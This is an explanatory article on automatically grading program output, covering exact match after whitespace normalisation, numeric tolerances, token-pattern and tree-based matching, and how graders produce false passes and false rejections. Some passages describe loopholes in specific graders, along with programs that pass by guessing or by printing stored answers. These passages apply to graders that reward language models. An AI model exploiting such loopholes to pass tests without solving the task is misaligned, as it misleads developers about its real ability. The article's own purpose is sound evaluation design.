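# Comparing Program Output by Exact, Fuzzy and Semantic Matching

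## Program output, reference output and the two ways a grader can be wrong

Output comparison grades a program automatically by running it on a prepared input and comparing the text it prints with an output known to be correct. Universities use it to mark programming coursework, contest sites use it to judge submissions, and AI developers use it to score code written by language models and to reward the models in training. A strict grader accepts only the same string, character for character, after evening out spaces and line breaks. A looser one tolerates small differences in numbers or wording, and some graders now use a language model to judge whether the two texts mean the same. Strict graders tend to reject correct answers that look unusual, while loose ones can accept wrong answers that resemble correct ones.

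### One grading run

*Toward More Robust Automatic Analysis of Student Program Outputs* (Poon, Wong and colleagues, 2016) uses a beginner's exercise in which the student writes a program that asks for three numbers and prints a message showing their average. To grade it, the instructor prepares test cases, each pairing an input with a reference output, the text that a correct program should print. For the input 56 81 86, the reference output is "The average of 3 numbers is 74.33".

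The grader runs the student's program and feeds it the three numbers as though someone had typed them. The program prints to standard output (stdout), the text stream that normally appears on the screen, and the grader captures this text as the candidate output. If the program crashes or runs past its time limit, the test fails without any comparison. Otherwise the grader applies its criterion to the candidate and the reference, records a verdict of accept or reject, and moves on to the next test case.

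A program usually counts as correct only if the grader accepts its output in every test run, as in the systems that Poon and colleagues describe. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a collection of competition problems with new test cases and applied the same rule when using it to train a language model. The model earned a reward of +1 when its program passed all the tests and −1 when it failed any.

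When a program must pass every test, wrongly rejecting one output does more harm than wrongly accepting one. A wrongly accepted output does no harm if the program fails another test, but a single wrongly rejected output fails the whole program. Adding tests doesn't correct a rejection caused by formatting, because a program that prints "Mean" where the reference has "average" will do so on every test.

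### Where the reference output comes from

Someone has to know the correct output before a program's output can be compared with it. Software testers call this the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The term dates back to William Howden's work in 1978. A precise specification can sometimes serve as the oracle. Where no such specification exists, a person has to judge the output.

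Graders mostly avoid the problem by using a stored reference output in place of a general oracle. An instructor who sets an exercise normally already has a correct program, or the exact correct outputs, in mind. Large datasets also use stored outputs. Wang and colleagues had a language model write a program that generates inputs, then ran a trusted solution on those inputs and stored its output. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same method.

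This shortcut can produce wrong reference outputs when the test inputs are invalid. When Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated test cases in the older CodeContests dataset, only 67.1% had inputs that met the constraints in the problem statements. On an invalid input, the trusted solution may print something meaningless, which the dataset then stores as the correct output. Professional problem setters also make mistakes. One problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, had an incorrect test case.

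The reference output is less reliable when there is no trusted solution and a language model has to predict it. *Nexus* (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write complete tests from problem descriptions in seven benchmarks, and traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. On six of the benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the errors lay in the expected output; on the seventh, none lay in the input. Showing the model the code does not necessarily help. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews earlier findings that expected outputs written by models tend to record what a program does, not what it should do, and that tests written from faulty code detect about 14% of faults instead of 25%. No comparison criterion can correct a wrong reference output, so even a perfectly faithful comparison will accept programs that share the mistake and reject those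 that avoid it.

### False passes and false rejections

Suppose, then, that the reference output is right. The comparison can still fail in two directions. A false pass is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false rejection is a correct output that it rejects. The averaging exercise shows both risks. Here are four outputs that student programs might print for 56 81 86:

- "The average of 3 numbers is 74.33", identical to the reference
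- "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333", correct
- "74.33 is the average of 3 numbers", correct
- "The average of 3 numbers is 74.38", wrong

The two correct outputs that differ from the reference are admissible variants. Poon and colleagues give them, apart from a full stop, as outputs that an instructor may well accept because they have essentially the same meaning. A grader that requires equal strings rejects both, making two false rejections and no false pass. Loosening the criterion risks a false pass because the wrong output is the closest of the three to the reference. It differs in a single character, while the correct variants have different words or a different word order. A grader that measured only textual similarity would accept the wrong average before either correct variant.

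Barr and colleagues define the two errors logically by comparing a real oracle with a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right according to the ground truth, which rules out false passes. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, which rules out false rejections. Either property is of little use alone, since an oracle could be sound by rejecting every output or complete by accepting every output. They add that a test oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

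In practice, graders have neither property in full, so it helps to know how often each error occurs. The invented counts below are for a grader that has judged 100 outputs.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Wrong output | 2 (false passes) | 38 | 40 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false rejection rate. The true negative rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader rejects, here 38 of 40, or 95%, which leaves a false pass rate of 5%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 54 of 56, or about 96%.

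Precision depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the grader. Suppose the same grader receives 1,000 outputs on a hard task, of which only 100 are correct. It accepts 90 of the correct outputs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so precision falls to two thirds although neither error rate has changed. A false pass rate that has little effect on easy tasks can therefore mean that a third of the accepted outputs on hard tasks are wrong.

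Cai and colleagues call a wrong solution that passes the tests a false positive. People who write bug-finding tools often use the same term for the opposite error, a warning about correct code. The terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

Judging programs also differs from judging outputs. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, treats a problem's whole test suite as one classifier. Its true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that pass, and its true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions that fail. Cai and colleagues measured their dataset this way against about 11 million solutions and found an average true positive rate of 89.37%, meaning that roughly one correct solution in ten failed, and a true negative rate of 90.89%.

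Such figures cannot be read as error rates of the comparison, since they mix several causes. A wrong program may pass because no test triggers its bug, even when the grader has judged every output correctly. Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 problems in the original CodeContests whose tests failed nearly all correct submissions. They attributed this mainly to invalid test cases and missing checkers, the programs that decide whether an output is valid for its input. Only the missing checkers caused comparison errors. Many problems have several right answers, and without a checker, a correct answer failed whenever it differed from the stored one.

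### What counts as an admissible variant

Some of the best evidence on how correct outputs differ from their references comes from student programs. In *An Experimental Prototype for Automatically Testing Student Programs Using Token Patterns*, Tang, Yu and Poon (2010) sampled past student submissions from different courses and read the outputs that their own grading system had rejected. They separated the truly incorrect outputs from those they would have accepted, and found that the acceptable ones differed from the reference outputs in six ways.

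Tang and colleagues list several ways a program's output can differ from the reference output. It can contain typos, such as "aevrage" for "average", or equivalent words, such as "mean" for "average". Numbers can have more or fewer decimal places. Presentation can differ, which includes spacing and the relative position of items in the output. Ordering and punctuation can also differ, but ordering does not matter in some exercises and punctuation does not matter in most. Tang and colleagues warn that the list reflects their sample and is not exhaustive. The list also does not show how common each kind of difference is.

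One output can combine several of these differences. "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333" uses an equivalent word, adds precision and replaces "is" with a colon. "74.33 is the average of 3 numbers" changes only the arrangement, but that is a considerable change for a program that reads from left to right. To deal with such variation, Tang and colleagues attach a separate matching rule to each word and number of the reference output, which handles the first variant better than the second.

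None of the six differences is acceptable in every exercise. A different order is an error if the exercise is to sort a list, and spacing matters if the task is to print a calendar with aligned columns. Somebody has to decide which differences to allow for each exercise, and Tang and colleagues appeal to what a "reasonable" human assessor would accept.

Instructors differ on how closely a program's output must match the sample output. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption of Computer Programming Exercises for Automatic Assessment*, discuss an exercise on converting miles to kilometres whose sample output is "10 mi converts to 16.09 km". They report that many instructors would also accept "10 Miles convert to 16.09 Kilometers." They also quote a much stricter instructor, whose sample output was "Volume = 360" and who told students in advance that a lower-case "v", missing spaces around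 the equals sign or a final full stop would each make the answer wrong. Despite the warning, Yu and colleagues consider this practice harmful to learning, because it draws attention away from the programming, and no list of forbidden outputs can be complete.

Whether an output is acceptable can depend on the purpose of the exercise, even when the number is off. In a case study by Poon and colleagues, 18 students wrote programs to store marks in an array and print their average with a bar chart. For marks of 30, 20 and 50, the reference gave the average as 33.33. The existing grader, which trimmed blanks at the ends and ignored capitals, rejected three kinds of output that the instructor considered admissible. One printed 33.3333, another left out the spaces around the equals sign, and the third printed 33 because the program had used whole-number arithmetic. The instructor accepted 33 because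 the exercise was about arrays. In an exercise about arithmetic, the same output might well be wrong, and a grader could not distinguish the two cases by comparing the output with the reference.

### How far people agree

If admissibility rests on human judgement, it matters whether people agree, and on single outputs they mostly seem to. Poon and colleagues cite a 2013 exploratory study in which instructors agreed reasonably well overall on which variants were admissible, though, "unsurprisingly, not 100%".

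Agreement looks much poorer when people grade whole programs. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) had 28 students at a British university, 21 of whom had never graded before, mark first-year Java projects in groups of four. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree completely and 0 or below when they agree no more than chance would predict. For correctness, alpha averaged 0.220, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggests as the minimum even for tentative conclusions. Graders were also inconsistent with themselves. When they graded the same project again in a later batch, their second grade for correctness differed from the first by an average of 1.8 steps on a scale from F to A++.

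The low alpha somewhat overstates the disagreement, because alpha underestimates agreement when one grade dominates, and most of these projects received high grades. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, averaged 0.629 for correctness, still below the threshold but not close to chance. The graders were also inexperienced. *What are we thinking when we grade programs?* reports that the scores of four experienced instructors correlated at 0.81 on one programming problem, despite their different scales and approaches. This means they ranked the programs similarly, but they could still have disagreed about which ones should pass. Experience also doesn't guarantee agreement. Albluwi (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Differences Between Graders*, found exam solutions that some instructors considered very good and others very bad.

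Much of this disagreement is about how much each strength or flaw should count. One Java project received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The two harsher graders marked it down for opening three windows, one of which did nothing visible, while the other two cared more about the optional tasks that the students had attempted. Albluwi likewise names the lack of an objective measure of a logic error's seriousness as a likely cause. A grader who only has to accept or reject one line of text seldom judges how serious an error is, which is probably why graders agree more about outputs. The instructor still has to make that judgment in cases like the average of 33.

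The remaining disagreement limits how precisely a comparison method can be measured. *Automatic assessment via intelligent analysis of students’ program output patterns* reports that a set of matching rules reached an accuracy of 0.8467 against human judgement on output variants. Some of the 15% or so on which the rules and the human judgement differed may be outputs on which two instructors would also have disagreed.

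## Exact comparison after whitespace normalisation

Exact match accepts a candidate output only if it is identical to the reference output. Most graders normalise the whitespace in both texts before comparing them, because a program can print the right answer with a stray space at the end of a line. How much whitespace they normalise can affect whether an output passes.

### The procedure and its variants

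The grader normalises the candidate output and the reference output in the same way, which may mean trimming, merging or deleting whitespace and may also mean converting capitals to lowercase. It compares the results character by character and rejects the candidate output if they differ anywhere, including in length. The grader captures everything the program prints, so a prompt such as "Enter three numbers:" or a forgotten debugging line makes the output fail.

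The table shows five variants, from strictest to most lenient. The reference output has "YES" on the first line and "1 2" on the second, and `\n` stands for a line break.

| Variant | An output that it accepts and the variant above rejects |
|---|---|
| Byte equality | only the reference itself, `YES\n1 2\n` |
| Trim line ends and final newlines | `YES \n1 2`, with a space after "YES" and no final line break |
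| Collapse runs of spaces and tabs | `YES\n1    2\n` |
| Split into tokens, ignore line breaks | `YES 1 2` |
| Ignore case as well | `yes 1 2` |

Byte-for-byte comparison can reject a program's output because of characters that are invisible on the screen. Windows traditionally ends a line with two characters and Unix with one, so the same program may pass on one system and fail on the other. Trimming whitespace from the end of each line removes this difference, along with any trailing spaces. Collapsing each run of spaces and tabs into a single space also allows a program to separate its numbers with a tab or two spaces. If the grader splits the text into tokens, which are the runs of characters between whitespace, the program can print its numbers in either a row or a column.

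Some comparison code deletes all whitespace instead of collapsing it. AllenSDK, a Python toolkit for neuroscience data, includes such a string comparator in its testing utilities. Deleting whitespace is riskier than collapsing it because it also removes the boundaries between tokens. Different numeric outputs can then compare as equal, since "1 23" and "12 3" both become "123".

A grader can make the comparison case-sensitive or not with any treatment of whitespace. None of the five comparisons accepts a different word or word order, so both admissible variants from the averaging exercise fail them all.

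### What contest sites accept

Contest sites have judged programs this way for decades, and most use fairly lenient rules. The *Problem Package Format* of Kattis, a platform for contests and teaching, describes its default validator as "essentially a beefed-up diff", after the Unix tool that compares two files. The validator splits both texts into tokens and compares them one by one. By default, it ignores case and treats any run of whitespace as equal to any other. The problem's author can set the `case_sensitive` flag to make case matter, and `space_change_sensitive` to reject changes in the amount of whitespace. Other flags set a numeric tolerance. Without one, the validator compares numbers as text, so "0.50" does not match "0.5".

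Yandex Contest's *Checkers* page lists most of the variants as ready-made programs. `cmp_bytes` compares two files byte by byte, `cmp_file` (the default) compares them line by line, and `cmp_file_nospace` ignores duplicate spaces. Two more come from testlib, a C++ library that contest organisers use to write checkers. `lcmp` compares the tokens within each line, so line breaks must match, while `wcmp` compares the whole sequence of tokens and ignores line breaks. For the example in the table, `wcmp` would accept "YES 1 2" on a single line and `lcmp` would not.

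Sites therefore judge the same output differently. Kattis accepts "YES 1 2" by default. The token checker described in piskoviste's *Batch checker*, part of the documentation of a tool for contest organisers, rejects it because it ignores spaces but not line breaks by default. Organisers can set an option to make it ignore line breaks too.

Under ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2024) for the world finals, output should follow the sample in the problem statement, but "extra whitespace within reason is acceptable". A stray space after a line or an empty line between two cases is accepted, but a gigabyte of blanks counts as a wrong answer. A token comparison alone would ignore the gigabyte, so a grader needs a separate limit on output size. Kattis gives 8 MiB as the typical limit. ICPC also accepts either case unless the problem makes case important, so "Yes" and "yes" are the same answer, but "yse"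 is wrong.

Contestants can lose time on stricter sites. In the forum thread *Issue in USACO 2022 December Contest, Silver Problem 3. Range Reconstruction*, people discuss rejected answers to a problem from the American computing olympiad. One contestant reports that removing trailing whitespace or a newline fixed the rejection. The verdict had given little indication of the cause, and the contestant had first suspected a misreading of the question. A single forum post doesn't show how often this happens.

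### Why "presentation error" is disappearing

Some judging systems used to give the verdict "presentation error" when the only fault was that the output did not follow the format in the problem statement. According to ICPC's notes, there is no such verdict, and a contestant who misspells "impossible" gets "wrong answer". Codeforces, a large contest site, is also replacing "presentation error" with "wrong answer" because the two are usually hard to tell apart, according to Zlobober, a Codeforces user who wrote a guide to checkers.

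Zlobober's own example shows how hard it is to separate wrong answers from presentation errors. The task is to add two integers between −1000 and 1000, and the checker reads one integer from the contestant's output, which must lie between −2000 and 2000. If the sum is 5 and the program prints 1999, the verdict is "wrong answer". If it prints 2001, which is out of range, the verdict is "presentation error", although the program has made the same kind of mistake and its output is correctly formatted. A missing number is also ambiguous, since the program may have failed to compute it or only failed to print it. The functions in testlib are inconsistent too. A commenter on the guide asks why those that read integers report a presentation error while some that read words report a wrong answer.

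The distinction between format errors and wrong answers has faded even in systems that still have separate codes for them. The contest software at the University of Waterloo uses code 1 for a format error and code 2 for a wrong answer. Checkers from Polygon, the tool Codeforces problem setters use to prepare problems, use 1 for a wrong answer and 2 for a presentation error. Waterloo's *polygon checker wrapper* changes 1 to 2 and leaves every other code unchanged, so both verdicts become "wrong answer".

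This matters little in a contest, because a submission with either verdict fails. It matters more to students and developers who want to know whether a program's output had the wrong content or only the wrong formatting, because they have to compare the two texts again under a looser rule.

### What benchmark code accepts

Benchmarks for language models often take their problems from contest sites but use their own comparison code. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. They left out problems that accept several correct answers, though the errata list seven that they missed. To compare outputs, they modified the checker from an earlier benchmark, APPS, fixing some cases it had not handled and simplifying it to suit their own problems.

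An adapted copy of this code is in AReaL, a system for training language models by reinforcement learning. The file came in with inclusionAI's *Support functioncall for math and code verify*, a change to the system's source code. When a program prints its answer, the function tries the following comparisons in order and accepts the output as soon as one succeeds:

1. It trims whitespace from the beginning and end of each text as a whole and tests whether the results are equal.
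2. It trims every line of the candidate output and tests again.
3. It trims every line of the reference output, drops the blank lines there, and compares the result with the candidate's lines as printed.
4. It drops the blank lines from the candidate output too.
5. If every line consists of a single number, it converts the lines to numbers and accepts them if they are close enough. It skips this step when all the lines are whole numbers.

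The function doesn't merge spaces within a line, join lines or ignore case. It therefore rejects "yes" when the expected output is "YES" and "1  2" when it is "1 2", although Kattis's default accepts both. A program that passes under a lenient contest checker could fail here because of its formatting alone.

The chain of fallbacks also, oddly, rejects some combinations of whitespace differences that it accepts separately. Suppose the reference lines are "YES" and "1 2". The function accepts an output with a space after "YES" (step 2) or a blank line between the two lines (step 4), but it rejects an output with both, because step 2 keeps the blank line and step 4 keeps the space.

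The numeric step can accept wrong answers. It uses a NumPy routine that by default allows a difference of about one part in 100,000. Whole numbers are supposed to be exempt, but the function treats a line as a whole number only if it contains nothing but digits, so a minus sign disqualifies it. If the correct answer is −1000001, a program that prints −1000000 passes, although the same error would fail without the minus signs. A single negative number anywhere in the output switches all the lines to the looser comparison.

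For problems that ask for a function instead of a program that prints, the code compares the returned value with the reference value. It also accepts a value equal to the first element of the reference list, presumably because some datasets wrap each answer in an extra list. A function that should return [3, 1, 2] therefore also passes if it returns 3.

Two looser comparisons remain in the file but are commented out. The first turned each line into an unordered set of tokens and ignored line order. Under that rule "3 1 2" equals "1 2 3", so a program that prints the numbers unsorted would pass a sorting exercise. The second did the same after rounding numbers to three decimal places.

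The grader in CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, also descended from the APPS code, takes the opposite approach. It converts everything to lowercase, collapses all whitespace including line breaks, and compares token by token. Two tokens also match if they are equal as integers or differ by less than 0.01 as decimals. This decimal tolerance is loose for small answers. If the correct answer is a probability of 0.004, a program that always prints 0 passes.

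CCFlows also includes incomplete tests because it takes them from web pages, where long inputs or outputs can end in "...". For these tests, an optional setting makes the grader drop the last line of the candidate output and compare the texts only up to the length of the shorter one. If nothing is left to compare, the grader accepts the output, so a program that prints one arbitrary line can pass. The setting is off by default in the main function but on in two lower-level functions.

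Two graders derived from the same benchmark thus handle case, spacing, line breaks and small numbers differently. When a developer reports that a model's programs passed on "exact match", readers cannot tell from that phrase alone which outputs were accepted.

### Wrong layouts that pass

Normalisation assumes that whitespace carries no meaning. That holds for most contest problems, whose answers are a few numbers or words, but it fails when the exercise is about layout. Suppose a student has to print a centred pyramid, as on the left, and prints the one on the right:

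```
  *          *
 ***         ***
*****        *****
```

The function in AReaL accepts the second pyramid at step 3, where it trims the reference lines. The comparison removes the spaces, and printing them was the only hard part of the exercise.

Ignoring whitespace is worse for calendars, where a date's position shows its weekday. A student might print the dates of a month in rows of seven, beginning under the correct weekday. If the grader ignores line breaks, every 30-day month is the same sequence of tokens, from 1 to 30, so a program that starts the month on the wrong day passes. Comparing the tokens line by line, as `lcmp` does, catches rows that break in the wrong place, but still accepts a first row in the wrong columns because it ignores the spaces before the first date. Any program that prints Python code has the same problem, because indentation determines what the code does.

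Ignoring case can cause a similar problem. If an exercise asks for a program that converts a word to capitals, a grader that ignores case accepts a program that prints its input unchanged. The right settings depend on the exercise, so Kattis lets each problem's author change them.

A grader can also fail by comparing too little of the output. Yandex Contest's documentation includes a sample Python checker that reads one line from each file, trims both lines and compares them. This works for one-line answers, but an organiser who copied it for a problem with longer answers would accept any output whose first line was right.

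### Lucky and stored answers

Even a perfect comparison can pass a wrong program, because a wrong program can print the right outputs. This happens more easily when the answers are shorter. If each test has a single yes/no answer and a program guesses at random, it passes k independent tests with probability (1/2)^k, which is 1 in 32 for five tests and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Jain and colleagues provide about 17 tests per problem on average, which would reduce the chance to 1 in 131,072.

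Those figures understate the chance that a wrong program passes, for two reasons. First, real programs rarely guess at random. A program that always prints "YES" passes if every test has that answer, and test writers do not always balance "YES" and "NO" answers. If nine answers in ten are "YES" and the tests are drawn independently, this program passes all 17 tests with probability 0.9^17, or about 17%. Second, a language model can make many attempts. With five tests, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 100 independent guessing programs passes them all.

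The usual way to keep a program from passing by guessing is to put many questions into one test. A file with 100 yes/no cases produces 100 lines of output, all of which have to match. It also helps to ask for more than a yes or no, such as the number of solutions instead of whether one exists.

A program that looks up each input in a table and prints the stored reference output is harder to deal with. Every output is correct, so no comparison, exact or lenient, can catch it. Only tests that its author has not seen can do so, because the table can hold only inputs that the author knew. Contest sites therefore keep most of their tests hidden. Jain and colleagues likewise judge programs on tests that the model has not seen. Where they could not obtain a site's hidden tests, as with LeetCode, they had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate new inputs.

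A model can pass hidden tests with a correct solution it memorised during training. Jain and colleagues found signs of such memorisation when one DeepSeek model's scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. The grader is right to accept a memorised solution, because the program works, but the benchmark becomes a worse measure of the model's ability to solve new problems.

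### What strict equality offers

Despite these limits, exact match remains the default on many contest sites, partly because it always gives the same verdict on the same two texts. Scores can still vary slightly between runs for reasons unrelated to the comparison. LiveCodeBench warns that time limits alone can shift results by up to 0.3 points.

Token comparison is also fast. It reads each text once, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the output. Piskoviste's documentation advises against its `diff`-based checker because in some cases the time grows with the square of the length.

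Anyone can also trace a verdict back to its cause. The grader can show the first pair of tokens that differ, and the student or developer can judge whether the verdict is fair. Verdicts become harder to explain as a grader adds fallbacks. A problem statement can easily include the rule "the tokens must be equal", but people have to read the code of AReaL's function to predict how it will handle an extra space and a blank line.

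Exact comparison is fair when the problem statement specifies the output format completely. If it specifies "print YES or NO" and includes a sample output, a program that prints "The answer is yes" has ignored an instruction, which would be a real fault in work where another program reads the output. If the grader has no numeric tolerance, the problem's author must also specify the number of decimal places and how to round, or correct programs will fail on the last digit.

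Yu and colleagues objected that very tight rules, such as the instructor's insistence on "Volume = 360", change what the exercise tests. Similarly, if a language model computes the volume correctly but fails for printing "volume = 360", the score measures its care with formatting. Contest authors mostly avoid the problem by asking for output with almost no formatting, such as one number or one word. Courses can't always do that, because beginners also need to learn to print a receipt, a table or a readable message. For those exercises, there is seldom one string that every good program would print.

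## Comparing token by token with numeric tolerance and word rules

A grader for readable messages has to accept "Mean" where the reference has "average" but reject 74.38 where it has 74.33. This takes a separate rule for each token, because one setting for the whole text can't do both. Contest sites use a simple version, in which words must match and numbers may differ by a small amount. Researchers in Hong Kong have extended the idea to words, for use in programming courses.

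### Absolute and relative tolerance

Correct programs often print slightly different decimals, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. A numeric tolerance is the largest difference at which the grader still counts two numbers as equal. If c is the number in the candidate output and r the number in the reference output, the two usual kinds are:

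- absolute tolerance a: accept if |c − r| ≤ a
- relative tolerance b: accept if |c − r| ≤ b × |r|

On Kattis, a problem's author can set an absolute tolerance a, a relative tolerance b, or both, and the flag `float_tolerance` sets both to the same value. When both apply, a number has to meet only one of them, so it can differ from the reference value r by up to the larger of a and b × |r|.

NWERC's *Jury Advice* (2025), written for contestants in the north-western European regional contest, gives an example in which the absolute and relative tolerances are both 10⁻⁶. If the correct answer is 0.005, the absolute tolerance allows the larger difference, so anything from 0.004999 to 0.005001 passes. If the correct answer is 5000, the relative tolerance allows more, so anything from 4999.995 to 5000.005 passes.

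Contests combine relative and absolute tolerances because each fails for some numbers. If the correct answer is 0, a relative tolerance permits no difference, so a program that prints 0.0000000001 after a harmless rounding error fails. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is too strict for very large answers. Around one trillion, neighbouring numbers in the usual double-precision format are about 0.0001 apart, so a program may be unable to get within 10⁻⁶ of the correct answer.

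The combined rule is only as strict as the looser of its two parts. A checker from the University of Waterloo compares two sequences of decimals and rejects a number only if it falls outside both a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and an absolute tolerance of 0.1. The absolute tolerance is the looser one for every answer below 100,000. That may suit a problem with very large answers, but in the averaging exercise the checker would accept anything from 74.23 to 74.43. If the answer were a probability, a program that always printed 0.5 would pass whenever the true value was between 0.4 and 0.6.

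Scientific software uses the same kind of rule. *Floating-point comparisons*, part of the documentation for the binary-star simulator COMPAS, describes a rule whose relative part multiplies the tolerance by the larger of the two numbers instead of by the reference, so the result is the same whichever number comes first. A grader needs this less because it always knows which number is the reference, and at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the two versions hardly ever disagree.

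Setting a tolerance also makes the grader more lenient about how a program writes its numbers. With a tolerance, Kattis accepts 3.14000000e-2 for 0.0314. NWERC likewise accepts 17.000000, 0.17e2 and 17 as the same number. Even a tiny tolerance therefore keeps the grader from wrongly rejecting "0.50" when the reference has "0.5". ICPC promises to state the tolerance in each problem that needs one, which tells contestants how many digits to print.

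### Rounded references and loose tolerances

The averaging exercise shows how a tolerance can go wrong. Its reference output is "The average of 3 numbers is 74.33". Suppose one student's program ends the same sentence with 74.3333, which is correct, and another's ends it with 74.38, which is wrong. The table gives the verdicts at three relative tolerances and the difference each tolerance permits.

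| Number printed | Difference from 74.33 | 10⁻⁶ (permits 0.000074) | 10⁻⁴ (permits 0.0074) | 10⁻³ (permits 0.074) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.3333 (correct) | 0.0033 | reject | accept | accept |
| 74.38 (wrong) | 0.05 | reject | reject | accept |

The true average is 223/3, or 74.3333…, so at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the grader rejects an output that is more accurate than the reference. The instructor introduced an error of 0.0033 by rounding the reference, about 45 times the permitted difference. If the instructor responds to complaints by loosening the tolerance to 10⁻³, which still sounds strict, the grader will accept the wrong average as well.

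It is safer to store the reference with all its digits and then choose a tolerance that fits the precision the exercise asks for. With a reference of 74.3333333333, the output 74.3333 passes even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but 74.33, the rounded value in the sample output, now fails. If the exercise asks for two decimal places, an absolute tolerance of 0.005 is about right, because correct rounding never changes a number by more than that. It accepts 74.33 and 74.3333 and rejects 74.34 and 74.38.

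A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would do slightly worse here, because it permits a difference of 0.0074 and so accepts 74.34. It does nearly as well only because the average is near 74. An average of one third, printed as 0.33, is off by 1% and would fail. For an average of 7433.33, the same tolerance permits a difference of 0.74, so it would pass a program that prints 7433 because it used whole-number arithmetic. A fixed number of decimal places corresponds to a fixed absolute difference, so the author of such an exercise should leave the relative tolerance unset.

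No tolerance helps with the words, so "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333" still fails at its first token.

### Giving each word its own rule

The token pattern method of Tang and colleagues extends this leniency to words. The instructor supplies the reference output, and the system splits it into tokens, each with a type such as word, integer or decimal. Spaces count as tokens too, so the sentence about the average has 13 tokens. The system proposes a matching rule for each token based on its type, and the instructor can change any rule. When a student submits a program, the system splits the candidate output the same way and matches it against the pattern from left to right.

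Here is the pattern for the averaging exercise, without the spaces, next to the first admissible variant. At least one space must separate the tokens, but extra spaces make no difference.

| Reference token | Type | Rule | Matching token in "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | word | ignore | none needed |
| average | word | allow synonyms and misspellings | Mean |
| of | word | ignore | of |
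| 3 | integer | same value | 3 |
| numbers | word | allow synonyms and misspellings | numbers |
| is | word | ignore | none needed |
| 74.33 | decimal | agree to at least 2 decimal places | 74.3333 |

The reference lacks the colon, but the default settings ignore punctuation, so this output passes. The same pattern rejects 74.38, which differs in the second decimal place, and 74.3, which has too few decimal places. Unlike a relative tolerance, the rule for decimals requires the same precision whatever the size of the number, so it would also reject 7433 when the reference is 7433.33.

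Tang and colleagues' prototype finds synonyms in a built-in dictionary and handles misspellings with Soundex, an old algorithm for finding names that sound alike. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. Both "average" and "aevrage" become A162, so the prototype accepts the misspelling. "Numbers" becomes N516 but "mumber" becomes M516, so the prototype rejects "mumber" and highlights it in red. The two typos are about equally harmless to a human reader, and the prototype treats them differently only because Soundex never changes the first letter.

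Soundex can also cause false passes, since some words with different meanings share a code. "Nine" and "none" are both N500. In an exercise on writing digits as words, a program that printed "none" for 9 would pass unless the instructor had switched the correction off. The list of ignored words can cause false passes too. Many standard lists include "not", and a grader that ignored it would treat "17 is prime" and "17 is not prime" as the same answer.

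The exercise on converting miles to kilometres shows that a token pattern can accept correct answers that a simpler lenient grader rejects. The reference is "10 mi converts to 16.09 km". A grader that ignores case and extra spaces accepts the same sentence with a few more spaces, but rejects "10 Miles convert to 16.09 Kilometers." According to Yu and colleagues, a token pattern accepts both. The pattern has to treat "mi" and "Miles" as synonyms, because if the instructor told the system to ignore the units instead, it would also accept the false statement "10 km converts to 16.09 mi".

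### Why a different word order fails

The other acceptable variant, "74.33 is the average of 3 numbers", does not match the token pattern. After the system skips the words it ignores, the reference consists of "average", "3", "numbers" and "74.33", in that order. The candidate begins with "74.33", so the system compares this with "average", finds a mismatch and rejects the output, although it contains every required token.

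A grader that accepts the tokens in any order would also pass "The average of 74.33 numbers is 3", which contains the same tokens as the correct output. The grader has to treat tokens that belong together as a unit, so that "3" stays with "numbers" even when the phrase moves elsewhere in the sentence.

Poon and colleagues built this grouping into their 2016 method, the Hierarchical Program Output Structure, or HiPOS. It uses a program that analyses English grammar to turn each output into a tree. The leaves are tokens, and the branches join them into phrases. In the reference output, one branch holds "The average of 3 numbers" and another holds "is 74.33". The instructor can attach rules to whole branches as well as to single tokens.

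For the averaging exercise, Poon and colleagues used these rules among others:

- The output must contain at least one number.
- The two main branches may come in either order.
- Some phrase in the candidate must have a similarity in meaning above 0.9 to "The average of 3 numbers", as scored by an online service.
- The word "is" may match any token or none.
- The final number must agree to two or more decimal places.

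HiPOS searches the candidate's tree for a branch that satisfies each part of the reference in turn, rather than comparing the two trees as wholes. In "Mean of 3 numbers: 74.3333" it finds the phrase "Mean of 3 numbers", which scores above 0.9, and then the number. In the reversed sentence it finds the same parts in the opposite order, which the rule on the main branches permits. HiPOS therefore accepts both admissible variants, while the rule for the final number still excludes 74.38.

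This flexibility makes verdicts harder to predict. A student can check whether two tokens are equal, but can't easily tell how a grammar program will divide a sentence or whether a phrase will score 0.89 or 0.91. Program output is also often ungrammatical. In Poon and colleagues' case study of 18 student programs, the output was "Average = 33.33" followed by a bar chart made of asterisks, though the grammar program still built a usable tree from it.

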